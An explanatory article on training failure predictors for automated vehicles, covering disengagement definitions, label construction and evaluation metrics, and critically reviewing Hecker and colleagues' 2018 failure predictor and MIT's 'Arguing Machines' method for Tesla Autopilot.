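# Predicting disengagements of automated vehicles from recorded test drives and takeovers

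## Disengagements, driving policies and the prediction task

An automated vehicle steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for at least part of a trip. Sometimes it stops before the trip is over because the software has detected a fault or the person behind the wheel has taken control, which is called a disengagement. Test vehicles record camera images, speed and steering, so there is usually a recording of the seconds before a disengagement. Since 2018, several research groups have used such recordings to train a separate model, called a failure predictor, to estimate how likely an upcoming disengagement is. A warning a few seconds ahead gives the person time to look up and the vehicle time to slow down. Developers with thousands of hours of recordings can also use these estimates to decide which parts to watch.

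### Who is driving, and who stops

The driving policy is the software that turns sensor data into driving actions or a planned path. In a modular policy, one component finds other road users in the camera and radar data, another estimates where they will go, and a planner picks the path for the next few seconds, called the planned trajectory. An end-to-end driving network maps camera images directly to steering and speed, without these separate components.

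During tests, a trained safety driver sits in the driver's seat, supervises the policy and intervenes when needed. The testing rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 (*Order to Adopt*) require the test driver to monitor the surroundings, supervise both the vehicle and its software, and be able to take over at any time.

A disengagement is the moment an automated driving system stops controlling the vehicle, whether the system or a human caused it. If the human resumes control by braking, steering or accelerating, the disengagement is also a takeover. Other sources define disengagements slightly differently. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, count events in which control switches to a human driver. California's former regulation, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* (California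 Code of Regulations), was narrower, covering a deactivation only if the vehicle had detected a failure of its technology or if safety required someone to end the automated driving. If a safety driver switched the automation off to go to lunch, the vehicle logged a disengagement that the company did not have to report.

Disengagements can be system-triggered, when the software detects a problem such as losing its position on the map and hands over control, or human-triggered, when the driver takes over from software that would have carried on. The proportions vary a good deal. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) reviews earlier counts from California, in which humans began about half of the disengagements in a 2014 to 2016 sample from the robotaxi company Waymo, but only 25 percent in a later sample that Boggs and colleagues examined. Some of the gap may come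 from how companies kept records, since before 2018 not all of them separated the two types clearly. The earlier studies also had a category for planned disengagements, which are no use for learning what causes failures on the road because testers injected the faults on purpose.

Whether the system or a human triggers a disengagement affects what a predictor can detect. Before a system-triggered disengagement, the vehicle's own data may already reflect the cause, for instance as a falling confidence value. A human-triggered disengagement depends on one person's judgment of the scene, and a cautious driver may take over in a situation the policy would have handled.

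### The learning problem

At time t the predictor receives a window of data, x(t), that covers the last w seconds: camera frames, speed, steering angle, perhaps the planned trajectory. Its task is to estimate

p(t) = P( a disengagement occurs after t and no later than t + h | x(t) ),

where h is the horizon in seconds. Nobody ever observes this probability. The log contains only what happened, so each window gets a label y(t), which is 1 if a disengagement followed within h seconds and 0 if none did. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters to minimise the average over all windows of

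−y(t) log q(t) − (1 − y(t)) log(1 − q(t)),

where q(t) is the predictor's output. The penalty is large when the predictor gave a low probability to something that then happened, or a high one to something that did not.

An invented drive shows how a log becomes a set of examples. A test car drives itself for 40 seconds and comes up behind a delivery van blocking the lane. The safety driver takes the wheel at second 40, steers around the van, and switches the automation back on at second 52. The recording ends at second 90. Let w be 3 seconds and h be 5 seconds, with one window ending at every full second.

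| Window ends at second | Windows | Use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 34 | 32 | negative: no disengagement within 5 seconds |
| 35 to 39 | 5 | positive: the takeover follows within 5 seconds |
| 40 to 54 | 15 | discarded: the window touches the takeover or human driving |
| 55 to 85 | 31 | negative |
| 86 to 90 | 5 | discarded: the recording stops before the horizon does |

That leaves 68 usable windows, 5 positive and 63 negative. The base rate, the share of windows that precede a disengagement, is 5/68, or about 7 percent.

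The researcher chooses much of this setup. With a horizon of 10 seconds, the same drive would have ten positive windows, though the car behaved no differently. The five positives also come from a single event, and neighbouring windows share two of their three seconds. If a researcher splits such windows at random, the test set will be full of near copies of the training data, and the predictor will look better than it is. Whole drives, or at least long unbroken stretches, have to be assigned to either the training set or the test set.

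Disengagements are also far too frequent in the invented drive. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) counts 224 reported disengagements in 2.71 million miles of Waymo's tests in California between December 2017 and November 2019, or one in about 12,100 miles. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, that is one in 484 hours. With one window per second and a 5-second horizon, roughly 3 windows in a million would be positive. Other fleets disengage more often. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, the reports for 2025 show that Nuro's vehicles had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles, or one in about 646 miles. On the same assumptions, that is still only about 5 positive windows in 100,000. Logs that include every routine switch-off would give higher figures, but at rates close to these, false alarms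 become a serious problem even for an accurate predictor.

Two kinds of neural network are common among the predictors. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image and combines their responses layer by layer, building from edges to larger shapes. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes a sequence one step at a time, updating an internal memory, so its output can depend on what happened several seconds earlier.

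### Scoring a predictor

A predictor outputs a probability, and an alarm sounds when that probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose a threshold flags 4 of the 5 positive windows and 4 of the 63 negative ones in the invented drive. Recall, the share of positive windows flagged, is then 80 percent. Precision, the share of flagged windows that were positive, is 50 percent. The false-positive rate, the share of negative windows flagged, is about 6 percent. Lowering the threshold raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

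To compare predictors without choosing a single threshold, researchers vary the threshold across its whole range, plot recall against the false-positive rate, and measure the area under this ROC curve (the AUC). The AUC is the probability that a random failure window scores higher than a random success window. The invented drive has 5 × 63 = 315 pairs of one failure window and one success window, so a predictor that scores the failure window higher in 284 of them has an AUC of 0.90. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the base rate.

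The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it is the AUPRC. Random guessing scores an AUPRC about equal to the base rate, the fraction of windows that are positive, which is about 0.07 in the invented drive. An AUPRC therefore means little without the base rate. A score of 0.30 is barely better than guessing if 28 percent of the windows are positive, but much better if 1 percent are.

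Neither area measures how early a warning comes. Lead time is the time between a warning and the disengagement it predicts. If the first alarm comes at second 36 and the takeover at second 40, the lead time is 4 seconds. In the studies that Song and colleagues reviewed, California's test drivers, whose job was to watch the road, took an average of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds to get from the alert to manual control. A one-second warning leaves even them almost no margin, and someone who is looking at a phone presumably needs more time. The horizon also limits which early warnings count as correct. With h at 5 seconds, an alarm at second 30 counts as a false positive, even though it might have helped the driver who met the van ten seconds later.

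### Why California's reports cannot train a predictor

Companies that test automated vehicles in California have had to report disengagements since 2014, so the state seems like an obvious source of training data. The annual release from February 2026, California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), covers more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025. It excludes commercial service under deployment permits and driver-assistance systems that require constant human supervision, such as Tesla's Autopilot.

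But the reports lack nearly all the data needed for the task above. The former rule asked for the type of road, a plain-language description of the facts, the party that initiated the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and each vehicle's monthly mileage. Companies reported monthly totals before December 2017, so Hong and colleagues could use exact dates only from then on. The reports contain no camera frames or speed traces, so there is no x(t). They also contain no negative examples, because uneventful driving appears only as mileage. Even the causes are hard to extract. For the U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024; ADS stands for automated driving systems), researchers had to sort them from the testers' own descriptions.

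What the reports do support is an estimate of how often a fleet disengages. Hong and colleagues modelled the expected number of events per day for vehicle i as

λ_i(t) = λ_0(t) · x_i(t),

where x_i(t) is that vehicle's mileage on day t, in thousands of miles, and λ_0(t) is the rate per thousand miles at that point in the programme. (The x here is a mileage, not a window of sensor data.) A falling λ_0 suggests that the technology is improving over the months. It gives no hint of which second of which drive will go wrong. Zhao and colleagues are wary even of the fleet-level use: in their view, extrapolating the trend helps a company plan its tests but cannot carry a claim that the vehicles are safe.

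On April 28, 2026, the California DMV announced regulations that replace disengagement reports with other measures, including system failures and hard braking (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). For tests with a safety driver, companies must now report each time the driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the software from reliably doing its part of the driving. The department's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set August 26, 2026 as the start of monthly reporting.

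The California DMV explained the switch in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It wrote that disengagement reporting had included any deactivation, even precautionary and routine ones, and had yielded no "meaningful safety insights". The claim that reporting included any deactivation is hard to reconcile with the old regulation, which covered only failures and cases where safety required the change of control.

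The new files provide more detailed data for training a predictor. Each entry gives the time of day as well as the date, coordinates to four decimal places (about 11 metres of latitude), and a cause chosen from a set of categories, with a plain description. Their drawback is that the reporting requirement no longer covers takeovers made purely out of caution, with no system failure.

The routine reports still don't include sensor recordings. The California DMV may ask a company for technical data from up to 30 seconds before a system failure, including speed, the software's braking and steering commands, and camera footage. This is almost exactly the data needed for a positive example, but companies give it to the regulator only on request, not in the monthly file. Such clips would also contain no ordinary driving, because they cover at most the 30 seconds before a failure. Researchers have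 therefore had to get their data from companies' own fleets, from volunteers' cars or from vehicles they ran themselves.

### Training one model on another's errors

Researchers trained models on the recorded errors of other models before applying the idea to cars. In 2014, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the failures of vision systems from the input image. Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, applied the approach to a small drone that flew through dense forest with a single forward camera. The drone's vision software estimated the distance to the trees, and a planner used these estimates to choose among 78 candidate paths, each 5 metres long.

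To find the software's mistakes without labelling images by hand, the team mounted a stereo camera alongside the single camera, ran both pipelines in parallel and treated the stereo depth as the truth. The training target for each image was the fraction of candidate paths that the single-camera software had correctly classed as free or blocked. A convolutional network extracted features from the current frame and the apparent motion between recent frames, and a simpler model turned those features into a failure score between 0 and 1. The team used 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for validation, keeping contiguous sequences together for the reason given above.

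They then discarded the images with the worst scores and measured the depth error on the rest. The learned score picked out bad images better than the vision software's own uncertainty estimate. It also worked for two other depth-estimation methods, the less accurate of which had a built-in confidence estimate that performed close to chance. In flight, a score above 0.5 made the drone dodge sideways for three seconds. With this safeguard, the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to intervene. The flights had no stereo reference, so the team could not check whether each alarm was justified.

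The drone study differs from the prediction task for cars in two ways. Daftry and colleagues used each image to judge whether the software was wrong at that moment, whereas the task for cars is to predict whether someone will have to step in later, for example in five seconds. They also had a measured error for every frame. On a public road, no instrument supplies the correct steering angle, and a disengagement log has only one event in hundreds or thousands of miles, often based on the judgement of the person in the driver's seat.

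## A failure predictor for an end-to-end steering network

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, treated human driving as the right answer, since a human driver gives a workable steering angle at every moment of a drive. They trained a network to steer and choose the speed from camera images, compared its outputs with what the human had done, and trained a second network to predict when the first would differ from the human. As far as they knew, nobody had tried to predict the failures of an automated driving model before.

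The difference between the network's steering and the human driver's serves as a failure label in place of a real disengagement. These labels are easy to collect because every quarter-second of ordinary human driving yields one, without an automated car or a safety driver.

### The driving network

The team kept the driving network small and simple because they wanted a sensible policy whose failures they could study, rather than state-of-the-art performance. Four times a second, the network receives the current image from a front-facing camera on the roof, the three previous images, and the car's recent speeds and steering-wheel angles. It uses these to estimate the steering-wheel angle and speed that the human driver is choosing at that moment.

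Each of the four frames first passes through the same ResNet34, a 34-layer convolutional network pretrained to classify photographs. Two further layers reduce each frame to 1,024 numbers. One LSTM then processes the resulting sequence, and two much smaller ones process the past speeds and the past angles. The network joins the three results and passes them to two output branches, one for steering and one for speed. Training minimises the squared error on both.

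On test recordings, the steering estimate was off by 3.66 degrees on average, compared with 4.15 degrees for an earlier network by Kim and Canny. These angles are measured at the steering wheel, and the front wheels turn far less. The speed estimate was off by 0.15 metres per second on average, or about half a kilometre per hour.

The failure predictor has the same architecture as the steering network, except that it outputs one of two classes, "Safe" or "Hazardous", instead of a steering angle and a speed. Hecker and colleagues call the underlying quantity scene drivability, meaning how easy a scene is for a given automated car to navigate.

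### From human driving to failure labels

Let A(t) and S(t) be the human's steering angle and speed at time t, and Â(t) and Ŝ(t) the network's estimates. With thresholds T_a for the angle and T_s for the speed, the network fails at time t if

|A(t) − Â(t)| ≥ T_a or |S(t) − Ŝ(t)| ≥ T_s.

Write g(t) = 1 for a failure and g(t) = 0 otherwise. The label then joins nine such values with a logical OR:

G(t) = g(t) OR g(t+1) OR … OR g(t+8).

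One step lasts a quarter of a second, so G(t) is 1 if the network fails at any of the nine time steps from t to two seconds later. The predictor estimates G(t) from the data up to time t. Because the window includes t itself, a correct warning can have a lead time of zero. The results do not separate early warnings from late ones.

The team tried three pairs of thresholds: a strict one (5 degrees, 2 km/h), a middle one (7 degrees, 3 km/h) and a loose one (10 degrees, 5 km/h). They trained a separate predictor for each pair but kept the same driving network.

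Suppose a human drives through a bend and the network's steering lags a little behind. The numbers are invented.

| Seconds after t | Human's angle | Network's angle | Angle gap | Speed gap (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 2° | 1° | 1° | 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 3° | 1° | 2° | 0.5 |
| 0.50 | 5° | 2° | 3° | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 8° | 4° | 4° | 1.0 |
| 1.00 | 12° | 6° | 6° | 1.2 |
| 1.25 | 17° | 9° | 8° | 1.5 |
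| 1.50 | 20° | 14° | 6° | 1.4 |
| 1.75 | 21° | 18° | 3° | 1.1 |
| 2.00 | 21° | 20° | 1° | 0.8 |

The speed gap never reaches even the strict limit, so only the steering determines the label. Under the strict thresholds, the network fails at 1.00, 1.25 and 1.50 seconds, so the label is 1. Under the middle thresholds, it fails only at 1.25 seconds, but the label is still 1. Under the loose thresholds, it never fails, so the same two seconds of driving are labeled 0.

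The OR also makes failures more common, because a window counts as a failure if any of its nine moments does. If the network failed at 5 percent of moments, each independently, 37 percent of windows would contain a failure. Real errors cluster, so the share would be lower, but still above 5 percent.

### Three sets of recordings

Hecker and colleagues divided about 150,000 short sequences from Switzerland into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part. They then ran it on the second part, compared its outputs with the human driver's, and trained the predictor on the resulting labels. They tested both the driving network and the predictor on the third part.

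The predictor needs recordings that are new to the driving network because a network does unusually well on its own training examples. On the first part of the data, which the driving network was trained on, its errors would be too small, and places where it would go wrong on an unfamiliar road would be labeled "Safe". A predictor trained on those labels would learn that the driving network hardly ever fails. Splitting the data this way leaves only a third of it for training the driving network.

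A year later, *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang, 2019) tried a different remedy, producing the labels with a deliberately undertrained driving network, which makes many mistakes. However, these mistakes may differ from those of the fully trained network.

Hecker and colleagues do not state whether they kept whole drives together when they split the data. If they did not, the results overstate how well the predictor works. They avoided this problem in a companion paper from the same year, *End-to-End Learning of Driving Models with Surround-View Cameras and Route Planners* (2018), by training on 24 routes and testing on 6 others.

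### What the predictor gained

To test the predictor, the team imagined a car that shares the driving with a human. They ranked the test scenes by predicted hazard, handed the highest-ranked ones to the human, and counted the failures that remained. They compared this with a car that hands over at regular intervals for the same total time. With 25 percent manual driving, they report a safety gain over regular handovers of 19.0 percent for the strict thresholds, 64.7 percent for the middle ones and 153.7 percent for the loose ones.

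The paper never defines "safety gain", but its figures make sense if the term compares the failures left by regular handovers with those left by the predictor. With 40 percent manual driving, regular handovers should remove about 40 percent of failures and leave 60 percent. The reported gain of 349.9 percent for the loose thresholds corresponds to a ratio of 4.499, so the predictor would have left about 13 percent. The table applies the same conversion to other entries. The gain cannot be the relative increase in failures removed, because even a perfect predictor would remove 100 percent instead of 40, a gain of only 150 percent.

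| Manual driving | Left by regular handovers | Strict: gain (failures left) | Middle: gain (failures left) | Loose: gain (failures left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | +6.9% (84%) | +23.1% (73%) | +52.5% (59%) |
| 25% | 75% | +19.0% (63%) | +64.7% (46%) | +153.7% (30%) |
| 40% | 60% | +34.9% (44%) | +116.2% (28%) | +349.9% (13%) |

On this reading, giving the human a quarter of the driving removed 70 percent of the failures under the loose thresholds and 37 percent under the strict ones. Large errors may be much easier to predict than small ones. Hecker and colleagues suggest that under the strict thresholds, noise in the recorded steering and speed obscures the signal. But the strict thresholds may also produce more failures than a quarter of the driving can cover. Suppose 60 percent of windows counted as failures under the strict thresholds, which the figures allow. Then even a perfect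 predictor with 25 percent manual driving could remove only 25/60, or 42 percent, of them. That would be a gain of 29 percent, so a gain of 19.0 percent would be a good result. The paper does not give the base rates, so readers cannot compare the three columns as measures of skill.

The handovers are also idealised. The human takes over instantly and cannot make a mistake, because the human's driving is the standard. Control may pass back and forth many times a minute. The ranking uses the whole test set at once, whereas a car on the road would have to set its alarm threshold in advance.

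A regular takeover schedule is a weak baseline. The team also compared the learned predictor with a stronger one, dropout uncertainty. Dropout switches off a random subset of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only in training, but if they leave it on afterwards and repeat the calculation several times, the spread of the outputs indicates how uncertain the network's prediction is. The human then took over wherever the driving network's uncertainty was highest. The learned predictor removed clearly more failures, which the team attributed to its being trained specifically to predict them.

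Later results support that point. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) predicted whether the paths planned by UniAD, a more recent end-to-end model, would lead to a collision. Dropout uncertainty had an AUC of 0.64, against 0.90 for the better of the paper's two learned monitors. Dropout uncertainty is still useful for other purposes. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) used it to give more weight to errors made where a model was unsure, and the weighted error tracked driving quality in simulation better than earlier measures did.

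### What counts as a failure

A human drove the car throughout, and the network's outputs never controlled it, so there were no disengagements. The labels therefore don't reflect a safety driver's judgement that something was going wrong, unlike the real disengagements used in later work with BMW's test fleet.

The human driver also kept the car out of situations that the network's mistakes would have created. If the network predicted a slightly wrong steering angle, the next image still came from where the human had steered the car, and the past angles and speeds in the network's input were also the human's. Those past values alone can predict steering well. In the companion paper, a network given only past steering and speed, without images, predicted the steering 0.3 seconds ahead better than one well-known camera-based network did. Hecker and colleagues removed these inputs from their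 later experiments in that paper, warning that in a real automated car the network's errors would feed back into its later predictions.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) suggests that this matters a great deal. It tested leading end-to-end models on turns. Four of the models planned the turn successfully in 86 to 95 percent of cases when they started from positions that a human driver had reached. When the same models drove by themselves in photorealistic simulators, they passed only 9 to 68 percent of the turns, even though the rule for passing was more lenient. Labels in the style of 2018 would capture the planning errors made from human-reached positions but miss most of the errors that occur when a model drives by itself.

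The labels also count errors that harm nobody. The label is 1 when the human brakes a little earlier for a red light than the network would have, or gives a parked van a bit more room. In a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 metres and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, an error of 5 degrees at the steering wheel turns the front wheels by a third of a degree. At 40 km/h, that moves the car sideways by about a centimetre in a quarter of a second and about half a metre in two seconds, which could matter a lot in a narrow lane. The OR gives both errors a label of 1, since a single moment of error is enough.

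Several studies have checked how well distance from a human's driving measures driving quality. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) found that two models with identical prediction error can drive very differently. Aich and colleagues repeated the comparison with 82 model variants on harder simulated routes. Two measures that count steering errors above a threshold, much as the failure predictor's label does, had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the overall driving score. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), Xu, Lin and colleagues at Waymo asked trained raters to score several possible paths through rare and difficult situations. One of the models closest to the recorded paths was rated much lower than most, while another that was further from them than many was rated near the top.

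These studies make it hard to treat a removed "failure" as an avoided accident. However, they compare whole models, so they do not directly measure how many individual labels are wrong.

### Errors from a missing route

Hecker and colleagues plotted the failures on a map. Many occurred at intersections, and others at sharp corners, in congested traffic and on city streets with many pedestrians. The researchers attribute the intersection errors largely to their own set-up, which did not give the driving network a route.

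At a T-junction, the camera image may look the same whether the human is about to turn left or right. A network trained to minimise squared error does best by predicting a steering angle between the two, which is wrong in both cases. Even if it picks one direction, its choice will differ from the human's about half the time, and the turn it chose may still be safe. So at least some of these labels arise because the network wasn't given a route, and a predictor could do well on them by recognising intersections.

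In the companion paper, adding a rendered map from a commercial navigation app to a single front camera cut the squared steering error from 0.967 to 0.808. In slow driving, where most turns happen, the error fell from 4.053 to 3.357. Both are reductions of about a sixth. Planned routes given as raw coordinates did not help, so the form of the information mattered. Most of the error remained even with the rendered map, either because the network made poor use of it or because slow city driving is also difficult for other reasons.

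The missing route information may also have favored the predictor in the comparison with dropout. Dropout estimates a network's uncertainty about its own parameters, which can be high in kinds of scenes that were rare in training. Junctions are common, so dropout may show little uncertainty there. The network's compromise angle can still be wrong, because the correct angle depends on a destination the network isn't given. A predictor trained on past errors can learn that the network often fails at junctions.

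Mohseni and colleagues had the same problem in 2019 with PilotNet, a simple steering network that also lacked navigation data and did badly at intersections and in sharp turns. Providing a route does not remove the difficulty. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, a planner that receives a driving command such as "turn left". They tried to predict when its planned heading would differ from the human's by more than 10 degrees. The command alone predicted these errors with an AUC of 0.795, mostly because they are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Within sharp turns, every predictor they tested was close to chance.

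Going the wrong way is a fault worth predicting when a driving system ignores its route. *Improving While Deployed* (2026), which draws on takeovers of an end-to-end driving system on real roads, reports that navigation was the largest category of problem, with 35.8 percent of the logs. In one example, the car fails to follow a right turn on its route. The 2018 network had no route to follow, so it could not fail in this way.

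### Later versions of the method

The 2018 result is out of date as a measure of what can be predicted. Its driving network used one camera and no map, and it output only the current steering angle and speed. Newer end-to-end models use several cameras and a driving command, and they output a planned trajectory for the next few seconds. Researchers still train a second model on the first one's errors, but they have changed the second model's inputs and labels.

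Mohseni and colleagues replaced the camera image with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most influence the steering output. At the same 5-degree threshold, their predictor caught 42 percent of failures from saliency maps and 18 percent from camera images when the human's steering angle was below 30 degrees. Between 60 and 90 degrees, it caught 68 percent with either input. They give no false-alarm rate, so it is unclear how much of the advantage comes from raising more alarms. They also suggest that their method outperforms the one from 2018. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because theirs is a share of failures caught and the 2018 result is a gain over regular handovers.

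*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) applies a related idea to current planners. In three end-to-end models, including UniAD, the pattern of influence across six camera views correlates with trajectory error. Computing this pattern requires running the planner many times, which is too slow for a warning in a moving car.

Xiong and colleagues' monitor instead predicts whether a planned trajectory will come within a metre of another road user's recorded position, so harmless differences from the human driver no longer count as failures. About 8 percent of UniAD's plans came that close. In simulated scenarios designed to be dangerous, braking to a stop whenever the monitor predicted high risk cut UniAD's collision rate from 63.9 to 23.7 percent. The label is still a substitute for real failures, because the recorded road users cannot react to a plan that nobody drove.

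Advani and colleagues show most clearly how much the choice of label matters, because they kept the planner and the recordings fixed and varied only the definition of failure. Their closest match to the 2018 label counts a failure when VAD's planned trajectory is on average more than 2 metres from the human's path over three seconds. A small network predicted these failures with an AUC of 0.924 from the vehicle's motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory. Much of the difference between the planned and human trajectories was in timing. Three seconds ahead, 79 percent of plans were more than a metre too far forward or back along the road, but only 32 percent were more than a metre off to the side. When the team instead defined failure as a plan that would pass within a metre of another vehicle or a pedestrian, the same inputs gave an AUC of 0.703.

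## Predicting Tesla Autopilot disengagements from a second network's disagreement

Unlike Hecker and colleagues, Fridman, Jenik and Reimer (2017) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had real disengagements, 6,500 of them, all from Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system. In *Arguing Machines*, they trained a second network to steer from video and compared its steering angle with Autopilot's. They predicted a disengagement when the two angles differed enough, and they report 90.4 percent accuracy in predicting disengagements in the next five seconds.

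Hecker and colleagues used a steering gap as the label, whereas the MIT method uses the gap as the warning and checks it against real disengagements.

### Ordinary drivers in sixteen Teslas

The recordings come from a study of people using instrumented cars in everyday life. Some drove their own car for more than a year, and others drove a car that MIT lent them for a month. *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports a total of 511,638 miles for 29 vehicles from four makes. The disengagement experiment used only 420 hours, or 45 million video frames, from 16 Teslas with Autopilot in control. The paper gives no distance for these hours, but at an assumed average of 60 miles per hour, the cars would have covered about 25,000 miles.

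On that assumption there was one disengagement every four miles, or four minutes, whereas the Californian test fleets report one in hundreds or thousands of miles. The MIT count includes every time control passed to the driver, whether the driver took it or Autopilot gave it up, so a disengagement doesn't necessarily mean that Autopilot failed. The count presumably includes drivers who switched Autopilot off to leave the motorway. The team nevertheless treated all 6,500 disengagements as scenes that a human could handle better, for instance because of poor lane markings or a complex merge.

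### A network that learns from Autopilot's steering

The second network has five convolutional layers followed by four fully connected ones, and it outputs a single steering angle. It was trained to match the angle Autopilot chose for each image while keeping the car in its lane, so nobody had to label the images by hand.

Most driving is straight ahead, and a network trained on all of it would learn to predict angles near zero. The team therefore capped the number of frames for each one-degree band of steering angle between −10 and 10 degrees. Of the 45 million frames, this left about 100,000 for training and 50,000 for validation.

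Instead of ordinary pictures, the network receives differences between pictures. The camera records 30 frames per second. If F(t) is the current frame, the input consists of three difference images:

F(t−20) − F(t−30), F(t−10) − F(t−20), F(t) − F(t−10).

Each subtraction works pixel by pixel, and the three results, which together cover the past second, replace the red, green and blue channels of a colour image. Suppose a pixel shows dark asphalt with a brightness of 60, except at t−10, when a white lane marking with a brightness of 200 passes through it. Its three values are then 0, 140 and −140. A pixel that shows the same grey sky throughout has three zeros. The subtraction removes whatever stays the same and keeps lane markings and other things that move across the image. It may also remove useful information, since a car ahead at a constant distance nearly disappears.

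The team tried five kinds of input. A single colour frame gave the largest steering error, and extracting the edges first reduced it. Three grey frames from different moments gave a smaller error, and both inputs with difference images gave a smaller one still. The input described above, which uses differences across successive thirds of a second, gave the smallest error.

### From a steering gap to an alarm

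To turn the gap into an alarm, the team first limits both angles to the range from −10 to 10 degrees and divides them by 10. Call the results a for Autopilot and n for the network. The disagreement score at time t is then

D(t) = sum of |a − n| over the last 30 frames,

and the alarm sounds when D(t) reaches a threshold δ, which the team set at 10. (The paper says only "difference", but the sum makes little sense without the absolute value, because gaps to the left and right would cancel.)

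In this invented example, the lane markings split at a motorway exit. Autopilot holds the steering angle at 1 degree, while the network steers increasingly towards the exit.

| Frames | Autopilot | Network | Network after limiting | Gap per frame, divided by 10 | Added to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 1° | 2° | 2° | 0.1 | 1 |
| 11 to 20 | 1° | 5° | 5° | 0.4 | 4 |
| 21 to 30 | 1° | 12° | 10° | 0.9 | 9 |

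The score is 14, so the alarm sounds. If the network had stayed at 5 degrees for the last ten frames, the score would have been 9 and there would have been no alarm.

A threshold of 10 corresponds to an average gap of 3.3 degrees over a full second. Kuhn (2022), who later rebuilt the method in the doctoral thesis *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, gives the MIT network's average error as 1.1, presumably in degrees. The average gap must therefore be about three times the network's average error to reach the threshold. Capping the angles at 10 degrees also hides disagreement in sharp bends. If Autopilot steers at 12 degrees and the network at 25, both count as 10 and the gap is zero.

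### What the 90.4 percent measures

For the test, the team defined a disengagement period as the five seconds before a disengagement and the one second after it. They sampled one-second windows "evenly" from these periods and from the rest of the driving, which most likely means equal numbers of each. They then varied δ and measured the false-positive rate and the share of disengagement windows that raised no alarm. The average of these two error rates was lowest at δ = 10, where it was 9.6 percent. Subtracting that from 100 percent gives the 90.4 percent figure.

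The 2019 version of the paper, Fridman, Ding and colleagues' *Arguing Machines*, describes the same number as the share of disengagements predicted, which would be right only if the false-alarm and miss rates were equal. An average error of 9.6 percent could also come from 5 percent false alarms and 14.2 percent misses. The 2019 abstract also says that humans had labeled these disengagements as challenging, but the paper describes no such labeling and uses all 6,500. This matters because another MIT paper, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, found only 8,729 "tricky situations" in 18,928 Autopilot disengagements.

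Equal sampling also hides how rare disengagements are. The five-second periods before the 6,500 disengagements make up about 2 percent of the 420 hours. If both error rates were 9.6 percent, an hour of ordinary Autopilot driving would contain about 70 seconds of correct alarms and 340 seconds of false ones, a precision of 17 percent. A predictor that never raised an alarm would be right 98 percent of the time. So the paper's statement that the method is 90.4 percent accurate for "any 1 second period of Autopilot driving" is only loosely true.

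The paper doesn't break the accuracy down by lead time, so the figure doesn't show that warnings come five seconds early. A window counts as a disengagement window wherever it lies in the six-second period, and some fall after the disengagement, when the human is already steering. These late windows alone cannot explain the result. If they make up a sixth of the disengagement windows and the method catches every one, it must still catch 88 or 89 percent of the others to reach an overall recall of 90.4 percent.

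A bigger worry is that, in the last moments before a disengagement, the predictor may partly detect a takeover that has already begun. The team's in-car version takes "Autopilot's angle" from the car's internal data network, which carries the same signal when a human turns the wheel. If the recordings use this signal too, a driver who starts to pull the wheel creates a gap between the two networks' angles before Autopilot switches off. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022), which analysed 98 trips by two drivers from the same MIT study, linked even small rotations of the steering wheel to Autopilot disengagements.

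This would also help to explain why the score is so high even though a method that compares only steering should miss many disengagements. Both systems may be steering straight ahead when a driver brakes because Autopilot is approaching stopped traffic too fast, or keeping the lane well when a driver wants to take an exit. Leaving out the last second or two before each disengagement would show how much of the accuracy depends on the driver's own movements, but the team did not report such a test.

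### What disagreement can reveal

When the two angles differ and no human has touched the wheel, the score is the same whether Autopilot is wrong, the second network is wrong, or both angles are fine. The method is meant to catch only Autopilot's mistakes. Both angles can be fine when, for example, a lane widens and one system keeps to the left while the other keeps to the middle.

Errors by the second network are probably the most common cause of disagreement. In the demonstration video *Arguing Machines*, the MIT team calls Autopilot "by far the superior" of the two systems but argues that a disagreement is still useful because it indicates a visually difficult scene. That is plausible for worn lane markings, which could confuse any camera-based system. But a small network trained on 100,000 frames will also struggle in places that Autopilot handles easily.

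Agreement can also mislead, because both networks may be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives the example of two systems that are wrong 5 percent and 10 percent of the time. Both are wrong in 0.5 percent of cases if their errors are independent, and in 5 percent if all of the better system's errors are shared. If Autopilot is the better system and the two give the same answer whenever both are wrong, disagreement would expose 90 percent of Autopilot's errors in the independent case, though about two thirds of the disagreements would be due to the other network's mistakes. In the fully shared case, disagreement would expose none of Autopilot's errors, and every disagreement would be a false alarm.

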